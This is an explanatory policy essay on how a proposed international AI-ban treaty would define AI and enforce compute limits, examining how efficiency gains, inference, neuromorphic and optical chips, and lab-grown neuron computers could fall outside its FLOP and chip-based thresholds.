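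Many other definitions of AI are related to the EU's. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents. They traced most official definitions back to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and through it to a well-known textbook. A shared definition makes cooperation easier, but it also makes regulators in different countries likely to overlook the same things.

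Sun and colleagues also found that the meanings of terms had changed over time. In 2022 the OECD described an AI model as a representation of an AI system's surroundings, but by 2024 it described a model as a core component that produces outputs from inputs. Language models had by then become the leading kind of AI, and it isn't clear that they represent any surroundings. The reviewers conclude that such shifts follow changes in technology rather than any deliberate effort to improve the definitions. The OECD changed the meaning of a basic term in two years, and an enforcer might have to apply its own terms for 200 years.

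The third test definition covers anything that could cause a stated catastrophe, such as human extinction, whether it is a computer, an organism or a committee. Because it is based on the purpose of the ban and not on any technology, no invention could make it obsolete as long as people still wanted to avoid the catastrophe.

In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernandez objects that the law has to act before the harm occurs. If the only thing that distinguishes a forbidden system is that it leads to extinction, a court cannot identify one before the extinction happens. Hernandez would instead ban the precursors that make the catastrophe possible. Nuclear agreements, for example, use definite quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, rather than referring to weapons that might end humanity.

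A law can forbid a bomb that could kill people without waiting for it to explode, because experts can tell whether a device is a bomb. The word "could" in the definition is harder to apply to AIs. Scher and colleagues say that they would have preferred to limit AIs by what they can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. A superhuman enforcer might make better predictions than a court, but its predictions would then in effect be the law, and developers could not know beforehand whether their project was legal.

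*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024) questions whether a definition needs to be precise, since the legal system uses fuzzy ones all the time. Hernandez answers that society can survive a court that confuses murder with manslaughter, but may not survive a mistake about superintelligence. Hernandez also expects companies to treat fines as a business cost and to do as much as a vague rule allows, as multinationals do with tax law.

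Hernandez wanted specialists to define dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to replicate without human help, and warned that policymakers would otherwise resort to limits on computation. Two months later, specialists at MIRI published a draft treaty that relied on such limits. They called computational resources "an available proxy" for capabilities.

### What compute limits do well

A limit on training compute satisfies much of the lawyer's demand. Before a training run starts, developers can calculate how many FLOP it will take, and so can an inspector who sees their plans. Scher and colleagues compare their limits to a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Each side has less room to interpret a number in its own favour than a phrase like "excessively powerful".

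Inspectors can also check the limit without understanding how the AI works. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A data centre of that size uses so much power that it is hard to hide. Few companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. An enforcer would therefore need to watch relatively few places and could leave hobbyists alone.

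The draft agreement also gives its inspectors a way to notice when computation becomes a weaker proxy for capability. They could test the models that developers train with permission, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and see how capable an AI can now be for a given amount of computation. If small models became more capable than expected, the technical staff would know that the limits needed to come down. This works only while developers keep reporting their training runs.

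Where to set the limit is less clear. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed international agreements to control AI. Four of them would ban training above a FLOP limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI requires, so even careful people can choose limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

The comparison with plutonium is also flawed, because AI developers have been reducing the computation they need by roughly two-thirds every year, and bomb-makers cannot do the same with plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and thinks that fixed thresholds are likely to fail for this reason.

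### How the limits decay

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount they need falls by a factor of *g* each year, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²⁴/*g*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use a *g* of 3. At that rate, the computation required would fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, in ten years, to 1.7×10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about 18 minutes to perform 1.7×10¹⁹.

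The compute needed to match today's forbidden runs would drop below 10²² FLOP much sooner, after 4.2 years. From then on, a developer could match those runs without reporting anything, and the list of approved methods would not apply.

That would not be dangerous in itself, because the drafters chose 10²⁴ FLOP as a level they expected to be safe with the algorithms of 2025. The amount of computation that a dangerous AI would need matters more. If that amount were 10²⁷ FLOP with current methods, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the same rate of progress would bring it below the legal limit after 6.3 years and below the monitoring limit after 10.5, with no change to the treaty's wording.

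The technical staff could keep lowering the limits, but the chip limit would also have to shrink threefold every year. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs. The permitted cluster would shrink from sixteen H100s to one ordinary PC in about four or five years, and inspectors would have to monitor people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and say it would be wrong even if it were.

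The draft treaty would ban research that makes AI training more efficient. The ban would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run over many small clusters, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Unlike the treaty's limits on training, this rule contains no number. It covers research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, so somebody has to judge where a line of research is heading. The training limits stay useful only if the enforcer also applies this rule.

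Checking for banned research is harder than inspecting a data centre. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and keep track of their jobs. But they acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach, and that some progress may be impossible to stop.

Suppose the research ban is very effective and holds the yearly efficiency gain to 1.2-fold. After 30 years, a result that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4×10²¹, which is below the monitoring limit, and sixteen H100s could finish the run in about three days. An unrestricted threefold yearly gain would have the same effect in five years, so the ban would make the limits last six times as long. That would be a great achievement for a treaty meant to last a few decades, but it would not be enough for an enforcer with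 a 200-year term. To keep a 10²⁴ result above the monitoring limit for 200 years, the enforcer would have to hold the yearly gain below about 2.3%.

Progress is also uneven from year to year. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If the ban otherwise held progress to 1.2-fold a year, one leaked invention of that size would bring almost eleven years' worth of progress at once.

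### How fast efficiency is improving

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. The paper's data ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Both Ho and the draft's first author, Aaron Scher, have since made higher estimates.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published a month after the draft, Scher examined models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a set of tests, he measured how quickly the least computation used to reach that score fell. The median decrease was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Allowing for other evidence, Scher expected a decrease of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

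A critic in the online discussion of Scher's post pointed out that the rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests an unreliable method. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that 3-fold was too low, but still thought Scher's figures were too high. Later models may do better partly because their developers tune them to the tests.

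Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though Ho cautions that the number is not firm. Other estimates are lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold, within a range from 1 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that estimate this requirement halves every six to eight months, or roughly a three- to fourfold gain a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach finds only a 1.6-fold gain when the data and model size stay the same.

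These rates would bring a 10²⁴ FLOP result below the monitoring limit at very different times:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 9.8 |
| Figure in the draft agreement | 3× | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2.6 |
| Ho | 10× | 2.0 |
| Scher, after the draft | 20× | 1.5 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) found that estimates still differed by an order of magnitude.

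The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Scher's figures describe catching up to a capability that somebody else has already reached. Followers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Ho mentions an early case in which a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of the computation to train. Under a ban, nobody could lawfully train a larger model to learn from, so distillation would mainly spread the abilities of models that already existed. The highest rates in the table therefore probably overstate how quickly people would approach capabilities that no AI has yet reached.

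Progress may also be slower for small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the gain in efficiency came from a few inventions that help large runs more than small ones. By its estimate, replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers accounts for 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of computation. As Ho describes the experiments, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, a rate measured on large runs will be too high for small ones, and the forecast of an 18-minute run after ten years will be too pessimistic.

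But the pattern arose while companies kept building larger data centres and had every reason to look for methods that suited that scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers what would happen if computation stopped growing. Progress might stall, because some algorithms are useful only at a large scale. Or researchers might get better and better at using small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A compute limit would give anyone who wanted to evade it a strong reason to try to do more with small training runs.

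The ten-year figure is uncertain, but the compute needed for a given result is clearly falling. Even at Gundlach's rate, a result that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than the monitoring limit within a decade, unless the research ban slowed progress.

### Computation after training

Developers can also make an AI more capable after training by letting it work on a problem for longer, or by having it produce many answers and choose the best. This uses computation for inference, which means running a model rather than training it. Inference doesn't change the model's parameters, so under the draft agreement it isn't a training run and adds nothing to the count.

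*Beyond Training* (2026) finds the same gap in every existing regime it examines. All of them impose duties on developers according to training compute, and none does so according to inference compute. The paper also suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses a lot of inference. The draft's two training limits differ by the same factor of 100. If that ratio held for smaller models, a model trained without any oversight could match one at the legal maximum, even if training methods did not improve.

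Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, could also improve old models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training. For a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is 10²³ FLOP, the draft agreement's limit for such work. The limit would therefore prevent a thorough rebuilding of a model that size, but not ordinary fine-tuning. According to MIRI's summary, about 30 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025.

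Scher and colleagues list inference among the developments that could undermine their limits, and their research ban would cover better inference algorithms. But they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI, so they designed the inspections to stop training and allow inference. They suggest, for example, connecting chips with slow cables, because with 2025 methods training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. These cables would offer no protection if inference itself became dangerous.

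Monitoring inference would be much harder than monitoring training. Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, notes that a model that took up to 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. It might therefore run on hardware below the chip limit. More hopefully, Barnett adds that a dangerous amount of inference might take so much computation that only large, already monitored clusters could provide it. That depends on how much computation a dangerous task requires, which will change as models become more efficient to run.

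The decision to permit inference also rested on a judgement about the AI of the time. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer. By October 2026, AI companies were already using AI to speed up their research into better AI, according to Tadepalli. By one measure, in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. An agreement that took effect now would also permit inference on these newer models, unless the negotiators rewrote that part.

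## Neuromorphic computers: machines that the usual units do not measure

The draft agreement's numerical limits all count arithmetic operations, either in total or per second. These limits work as long as AI runs on chips that do arithmetic roughly as an H100 does. Neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate some features of the brain, work differently. Engineers have been building them for more than a decade, so they are an easy test for a definition that might have to last 200 years.

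### Spikes, local memory and learning

An AI's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. An ordinary chip keeps most of them in separate memory and fetches them as needed. Fetching uses far more energy than arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the energy for one 64-bit read from separate memory as 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. A neuromorphic chip stores each neuron's weights next to the circuit that uses them, so the data hardly has to move.

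Most of its neurons are also silent at any given moment. In an ordinary neural network, every neuron passes a number to the next layer at every step, even if the number is zero. A spiking neuron keeps a running total instead. Each arriving spike adds the weight of its connection to the total, which leaks away between spikes. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets.

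Suppose the threshold is 1, half the total leaks away at each step, and two spikes arrive through a connection with a weight of 0.7. If they arrive in consecutive steps, the total reaches 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05 and the neuron fires. If one silent step separates them, the total reaches only 0.875 and the neuron does not fire. A neuron that receives no spikes requires almost no computation.

Spikes make training harder. Gradient-based training relies on small changes to each weight, but a small change usually leaves a spike unchanged. Engineers can get round this by pretending, during training only, that the neuron responds smoothly (the "surrogate gradient" method). They can also train an ordinary network and then convert its neurons into spiking ones, which preserves accuracy but typically makes the network slower. Some chips can also learn by local rules that change each connection according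 to the activity of the two neurons it joins. For example, a connection might strengthen whenever the first neuron fires just before the second. A chip can do this while it works, without a separate training stage.

### The largest machines

In 2024 Intel delivered a neuromorphic system called Hala Point to Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. It is the size of a microwave oven and contains 1,152 of the company's Loihi 2 chips, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion connections between them, called synapses. It uses at most 2,600 watts and performs up to 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second.

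Zhejiang University in China followed in 2025 with Darwin Monkey, which has 960 chips, more than two billion neurons and a typical power consumption of 2,000 watts. It has more than 100 billion synapses, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*, so it has more neurons than Hala Point but possibly fewer synapses. Its makers also designed a server around a single 12-inch wafer that holds 64 of the chips.

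These are research machines, but at least one large company has long-term plans for them. *Intel targets silicon photonics, in-memory computing beyond GPUs* (Liang, 2026) lists neuromorphic computing among the technologies on Intel's roadmap. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that chief executive Lip-Bu Tan wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one. Tan's benchmark is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

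### How many H100s is Hala Point?

The draft agreement allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. To convert other chips into this unit, Scher and colleagues use a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. An H100 performs 495 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The limit of 16 H100s is therefore a TPP of 253,440.

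Hala Point's published rate is 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If each of those operations is a full multiply-accumulate, its TPP is 2 × 20,000 × 8 = 320,000, or 20.2 H100-equivalents, and Sandia would have to keep it in a monitored facility. But chip makers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, as the drafters do when they rate an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. By that count, Hala Point's TPP is 160,000, or 10.1 H100-equivalents, and anyone could keep one outside a monitored facility.

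The formula also requires the "non-sparse" rate, which excludes any speed gained by skipping work. Some ordinary AI chips can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a regular pattern, and without this rule their makers could quote a higher speed. The rule matters much more for Hala Point, because Intel measured the machine's efficiency on a network with 90% of its connections removed and only 10% of its neurons active. The machine had to do only about 1% of the multiplications that the full network would have needed.

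The company also publishes a rate of 380 trillion synapses a second. The headline figure of 20,000 trillion is so much higher that it must consist almost entirely of operations that Hala Point skipped but an ordinary chip would have performed. If only processed synapses count, as one multiply-accumulate each, the TPP falls to 6,080.

| What counts as work | TPP | H100-equivalents | Above the limit of 16? |
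|---|---|---|---|
| Headline rate, one operation per multiply-accumulate | 320,000 | 20.2 | Yes |
| Headline rate, two operations per multiply-accumulate | 160,000 | 10.1 | No |
| Synapses actually processed | 6,080 | 0.38 | No |

A single Hala Point exceeds the limit on the first reading, but on the last, somebody could link 41 of them, with 47 billion neurons in total, and stay within it.

Counting the skipped work makes some sense, because if an ordinary computer needs 20 quadrillion operations a second to match a machine, the machine is in a way that powerful, however few operations it performs. But the test network's input was random noise, so the result doesn't show how powerful the machine is on useful tasks. People who use GPUs can also remove unnecessary connections from a network, and nobody counts the arithmetic they avoid as part of their chips' performance.

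Even more strangely, the formula would count a warehouse full of machines with plain on-or-off spikes as equal to no H100s. These machines never multiply, because each spike simply adds a weight to a total, so their multiply-accumulate rate is zero. Loihi 2 avoids this because its spikes can carry different values. An inspector would presumably count the additions instead, but would then be writing the rule. The formula can't be applied to Darwin Monkey using Zhejiang University's announcement, which gives the machine's neuron count, synapse count and power use but no operation rate.

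The limits on training have the same problem. At the headline rate, Hala Point would reach the monitoring limit of 10²² operations in about six days. If only processed synapses count, at two operations each, it would need five months.

It is also unclear when a training run on such a machine begins and ends. The draft's definition covers any method of learning, which should include local learning rules. Darwin Monkey's chips can learn while they work, and Intel hopes that language models on future systems will learn continuously from new data. Ordinary use of such a model would also train it, without end, so an inspection system that permits use and restricts training could not separate the two.

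### The category holds

Hala Point is still a computer. It is a computational system that can perform tasks requiring learning, so it could run an AI under the draft agreement's definition. It is also a machine, so the EU's definition can cover it. Article I would forbid a superintelligence built from spiking chips, and so would a ban on whatever could cause human extinction. Only the proxy is at fault, so people can fix it without reconsidering what they meant to forbid.

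The quickest fix under the draft, an emergency cut to the chip limit, would not work well. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff can immediately lower the limit of 16 for thirty days, but cannot change the formula behind it. To catch a Hala Point rated at 0.38, the limit would have to fall below 0.38, and a household with a few powerful gaming PCs might then exceed it. The staff would do better to propose a separate conversion rule for spiking chips, which both the United States and China would have to approve.

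### What spiking machines can do today

The gap in the proxy is not dangerous yet. Patel and Singh find that no current neuromorphic chip can run a language model as large as those leading companies use, and that the largest spiking language models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller. SpikeGPT, one of the few trained directly with spikes, has 216 million parameters. The largest ordinary models reportedly have more than a trillion, so they would not fit on Hala Point at one synapse per parameter.

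The bigger spiking models began as ordinary ones. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) converted four existing models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their method replaces each number that passes between layers with a short train of positive or negative spikes, so a 3 becomes three spikes spread over eight time steps. The smallest model's average score on six question-answering tests fell from 70.4 to 66.4, and its operation count fell from 6.91 trillion to 0.75 trillion.

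Most of this ninefold reduction comes from using 4-bit numbers, not from spikes. An ordinary version of the same model with 4-bit numbers has a count of 0.86 trillion, because the researchers' measure treats an operation on small numbers as a fraction of a full one. The draft agreement already guards against using small numbers to get under a limit on operations. It uses the total number of operations, whatever their size, if that gives a higher figure.

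By that count, the spiking model saves little computation. Its neurons fire in 21.6% of the eight time steps, which is about 1.7 spikes per number. Each spike requires one addition, where the original model needed one multiplication and one addition, so the spiking version performs roughly 86% as many operations. More importantly, somebody had already trained the original by ordinary methods, and a limit on training compute would have applied to that run.

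*Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) describes a sparser model that stays competitive with its ordinary counterpart on tests of language understanding and common sense. It is clearly worse at predicting text, and its developers had not measured it on a physical neuromorphic chip. Xu and colleagues' energy figures are also estimates.

Xu and colleagues cite a language model on several Loihi 2 chips that used up to ten times less energy than small GPUs made for portable devices and ran up to four times as fast. Darwin Monkey runs a model based on DeepSeek. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, small neuromorphic systems have already beaten conventional ones on speed, accuracy and energy in several laboratories. These gains make spiking chips attractive for small devices, whereas the drafters are worried about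 data centres. A method for training large spiking models from scratch would make the chips a concern for the drafters too, and it would probably come from the kind of research that the draft agreement tries to restrict.

### Computing with light and voltages

Some optical hardware fits the units even less well, because it performs no separate multiplications that anyone could count. In one common design, engineers set the weights by applying voltages to a mesh of tiny light channels. Beams whose brightnesses represent the input numbers interfere as they pass through the mesh, and the light that comes out represents the result of a whole matrix multiplication. Another design sends light through a stack of passive layers, where nothing switches.

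An inspector could count the multiplications that a digital chip would need for the same result. But the formula also requires a bit length, and a light signal doesn't have one. Noise limits the signal's precision, so the inspector would have to decide what bit length matches that precision. A device rated at 8 bits has twice the TPP of the same device rated at 4. The same problem arises with analogue electronic chips, which compute with continuously varying voltages or currents.

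Optical computing is even further from frontier AI than spiking chips. Patel and Singh explain that converting signals between light and electronics uses most of the energy, and that no practical optical memory exists, so a language model's weights would still have to be stored electronically. Companies that set out to compute with light now mostly sell equipment that carries data between ordinary chips.

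### Other signs to look for

An enforcer might measure energy use instead of counting operations, since every physical computer uses energy. That would be a reasonable measure of Hala Point. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10.1 of them would use about 7,000 watts, compared with Hala Point's 2,600. A power limit set for GPUs would therefore be wrong by a factor of less than three, while the readings of the chip formula differ by a factor of 53. But a power limit would also catch other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters. And it would become useless if anyone achieved Tan's aim, because a machine that used no more electricity than a light bulb would not stand out.

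An enforcer can avoid the problem of units by testing what a machine can do. A spiking model that can design a pathogen is as dangerous as an ordinary model that can, and the same test would reveal both. However, the enforcer can only test a machine that has already been built and that it knows about. If the machine keeps learning, an earlier pass also goes out of date, so the enforcer would have to keep repeating the test.

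A cruder option is to time a new machine and an H100 on the same job and use the ratio to rate the machine in H100s, but that ratio depends on the job. TRT Haber's *Bilim insanları beyin hızında çalışan çip geliştirdi* (from Turkey's public broadcaster) describes a chip that computes inside its own memory and reconstructs the surface of the brain up to 478 times as fast as an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor. The chip covers 0.28 square millimetres and is built for a narrow class of calculations, so rating it at hundreds of A100s would be absurd.

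The same chip shows a weakness in monitoring the chip supply. The draft agreement counts only "advanced" chips, defined as those made with a 28-nanometre or newer process. This covers Hala Point, which uses a much newer process, but excludes the 40-nanometre brain-imaging chip, no matter how many are connected. A stack of passive optical layers is not an integrated circuit, so it also falls outside the definition.

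For now, chip supply is a good proxy for ordinary AI, because GPUs account for about 80% of revenue from AI chips. To catch a neuromorphic project, inspectors would have to follow all production at advanced chip factories rather than a list of known AI products. If older manufacturing processes turned out to be good enough for neuromorphic chips, inspectors would have to watch many more factories, most of which make parts for products such as cars and washing machines.

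## Computers made of living neurons

Several laboratories and at least two companies now process information with living neurons connected to ordinary electronics. Inspectors who tracked every chip factory would still miss these computers, because their working parts grow in a dish. The draft agreement needs little more than a better unit of measurement to cover spiking chips, but it is unclear whether its ban applies to living neurons at all.

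### How cells receive and send signals

The human neurons in these computers are grown from stem cells rather than taken from anyone's brain. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of the Australian company Cortical Labs, explains that technicians can turn cells from a little blood or skin into stem cells, then grow an indefinite supply of neurons from them. They place the neurons on a multielectrode array, a chip with many tiny electrodes that can both stimulate the cells and record their electrical pulses, or spikes.

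A conventional computer then runs a loop. It turns information about a task into pulses, for instance by choosing which electrode to use and how fast to pulse it. The cells respond with spikes. The computer counts the spikes in different regions of the array and converts the counts into an action, such as moving left. It then sends the cells a feedback signal that depends on how well the action worked. If the synapses between the neurons change in response, the same input may lead to a better action next time.

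### The DishBrain experiment

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected such a loop to Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to intercept a moving ball. DishBrain used about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells on each array. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. Activity in some regions of the array moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. After a hit, all the electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random stimulation.

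This feedback was based on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that neural systems act to make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, the cells should come to avoid misses, because misses bring noise.

The main experiment compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen, over 399 sessions. The controls were arrays that held nutrient fluid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving the ball's position, and a simulation that moved the paddle at random. Only the 20 cultures that received the ball's position and the feedback lengthened their rallies. The human cultures played worse than the empty arrays at first but better than every control by the end. Kidney cells, which are electrically inactive, did not improve either, so the electronics alone did not produce the effect.

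In another 486 sessions, the researchers varied the feedback. Some cultures received silence after a hit or a miss, and for others the ball kept bouncing after a miss. Neither group improved over time, while cultures with the original feedback did. However, the cultures appeared to learn the game afresh in each session, and the researchers found no robust learning from one day to the next.

### The dispute over "sentience"

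Kagan and colleagues wrote that their neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior", and defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty neuroscientists objected to this claim in a letter to the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), and defended the wider scientific community's negative reaction as legitimate. The DishBrain team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that it had used "sentient" in a modest, technical sense. The team added that there are at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and proposed that papers include glossaries.

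Other people use "sentience" for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, which the Pong results do not demonstrate. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids the word because of this confusion. An enforcer that searched the scientific literature for intelligent artefacts would find a 2022 paper describing one in a dish. Counting it as intelligent would be right by that paper's definitions but badly wrong by many readers' definitions.

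### Machines for sale and the results of 2026

Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a successor to DishBrain, in 2025. According to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, it costs $35,000 and contains the filters and temperature control that keep the cells alive for up to six months. Customers can also rent one over the internet. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out remote access to brain organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Eight electrodes connect each organoid to a conventional computer, and researchers can train it with dopamine and serotonin as well as electricity.

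In one of the most careful studies so far, researchers from Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute used 26 cultures on CL1s to steer a simulated creature towards food on a six-by-six grid (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, *Embodied Neurocomputation*, 2026). The cells received one of three signals, indicating that the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The researchers tried 1,296 ways of encoding these signals over more than 4,000 hours and found 12 with which the cultures consistently improved. The best cultures scored about 1.2 times as much as a deep Q-network, a standard kind of learning software, after the same number of steps.

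That comparison favours the cells, because such software usually gets far more practice. A programmer could also solve the task with three simple rules. But the electronics did not change during a trial, and arrays without cells showed almost no improvement, so the learning took place in the cells.

At the University of California, Santa Cruz, Ash Robbins and colleagues trained mouse organoids to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. When a run of attempts went badly, an algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate. Jacobs reports in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem* that these organoids achieved good control in 46% of test cycles, more than ten times the rate of organoids that received random feedback or none. They had lost the skill after about 45 minutes of inactivity.

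Some experiments don't require the cells to learn. In reservoir computing, living tissue turns a signal into a complicated pattern of activity, and conventional software learns to interpret the pattern. Feng Guo's group at Indiana University used brain organoids as the reservoir in Brainoware, which it described in 2023. A team at the University of Bristol has since used organoids to process Braille. A touch sensor scanned the letters, a fixed code turned its readings into pulses, and software classified the organoids' responses. According to New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, the software identified 61% of letters from one organoid's response and 83% from the responses of three.

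Other results rest mainly on announcements. A video from Cortical Labs shows 200,000 neurons clumsily playing the shooting game Doom. Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game* points out that the Doom work is unpublished, and argues that neither Doom nor Pong demonstrated learning because nobody coached the cells. That seems too harsh on the Pong experiment, where cultures improved only if they received feedback. In November 2026 Cortical Labs linked 15 CL1s into a system named HIVE. Edwards (2026) reports in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* that early experiments suggest HIVE could outperform conventional AI at certain tasks, but no study has been published to check this against.

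All these systems are very far from general ability. Each handles one or two small tasks and relies heavily on conventional electronics. Researchers at Princeton recently grew tens of thousands of neurons through a mesh of electrodes and got the network to recognise patterns of pulses. Perfil's *Computadoras hechas a partir de neuronas humanas* says that a pocket calculator solves harder problems. Kagan says that the company's system is less complex than an insect.

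### Is a dish of cells a machine?

Two reasonable people could disagree about whether a CL1 counts as AI under the draft agreement, which defines AI as a "computational system" that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. The first would say it plainly does, because Cortical Labs sells the CL1 as a "code deployable biological computer". Its cells transform the data customers send and produce an answer. Steering towards food also requires action, and improving at it requires learning.

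The second reader replies that almost any process, including digestion, can be described as turning inputs into outputs. If neurons compute whenever they turn signals into actions, then mice and people are computational systems too, which the drafters can't have meant. The makers also distinguish their work from AI. The company contrasts its neurons with "traditional AI" on its website, and in 2022 Kagan and colleagues suggested that a general form of "synthetic biological intelligence" might arrive before artificial general intelligence. If the two are different, a ban on artificial general intelligence does not cover synthetic biological intelligence.

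The first reader could answer that the CL1 is artificial because somebody built it, while a mouse isn't. But the builders made the box and electrodes, and the neurons formed their own connections, so the culture was neither born nor programmed.

The EU's definition requires a "machine-based system". The CL1 as a whole looks like a machine, with its pumps and power supply, but the part that learns is alive. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition, which don't bind the courts, a biological system counts as machine-based if it provides computational capacity. The question for the CL1 is then whether what its neurons do counts as computation.

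A ban on anything that could cause human extinction would not need the words "artificial" or "intelligence". It would permit today's neuron cultures, which obviously could not cause extinction. The enforcer would have to predict what a much larger culture could do, just as it would for new AI software.

### What counts as training it

The draft agreement's training limits apply only to a process that optimises an AI's parameters, using any learning method. The drafters describe parameters as controlling how information moves through a neural network, and synapses fit that description almost literally. Zhou and colleagues include the changing state of the cells among their system's parameters.

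On the other hand, they reserve the word "training" for algorithms and say that the cells are "learning". Nobody sets the synapses or even knows their values. The synapses also don't always change for the better. In the worst 1% of set-ups, the cells' actions matched the signals less and less as the trial went on, which is hard to call optimisation.

If the cells' learning does count as a training run, someone has to measure it in FLOP. Taken literally, the count is zero, because neurons don't perform floating-point operations. An inspector could instead count each spike that crosses a synapse as two operations, as for a spiking chip. Suppose, for illustration, that a culture has 800,000 neurons, each of which has 1,000 synapses and fires once a second. By that count, it performs 1.6 billion operations a second and would need about 198,000 years to reach the monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP.

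Another inspector might ask how many operations a computer would need to simulate the cells. The number depends on how much of their chemistry the simulation includes. If the simulation took a million times the simple count, the culture would pass the monitoring limit in 72 days, well within the six months its cells can live.

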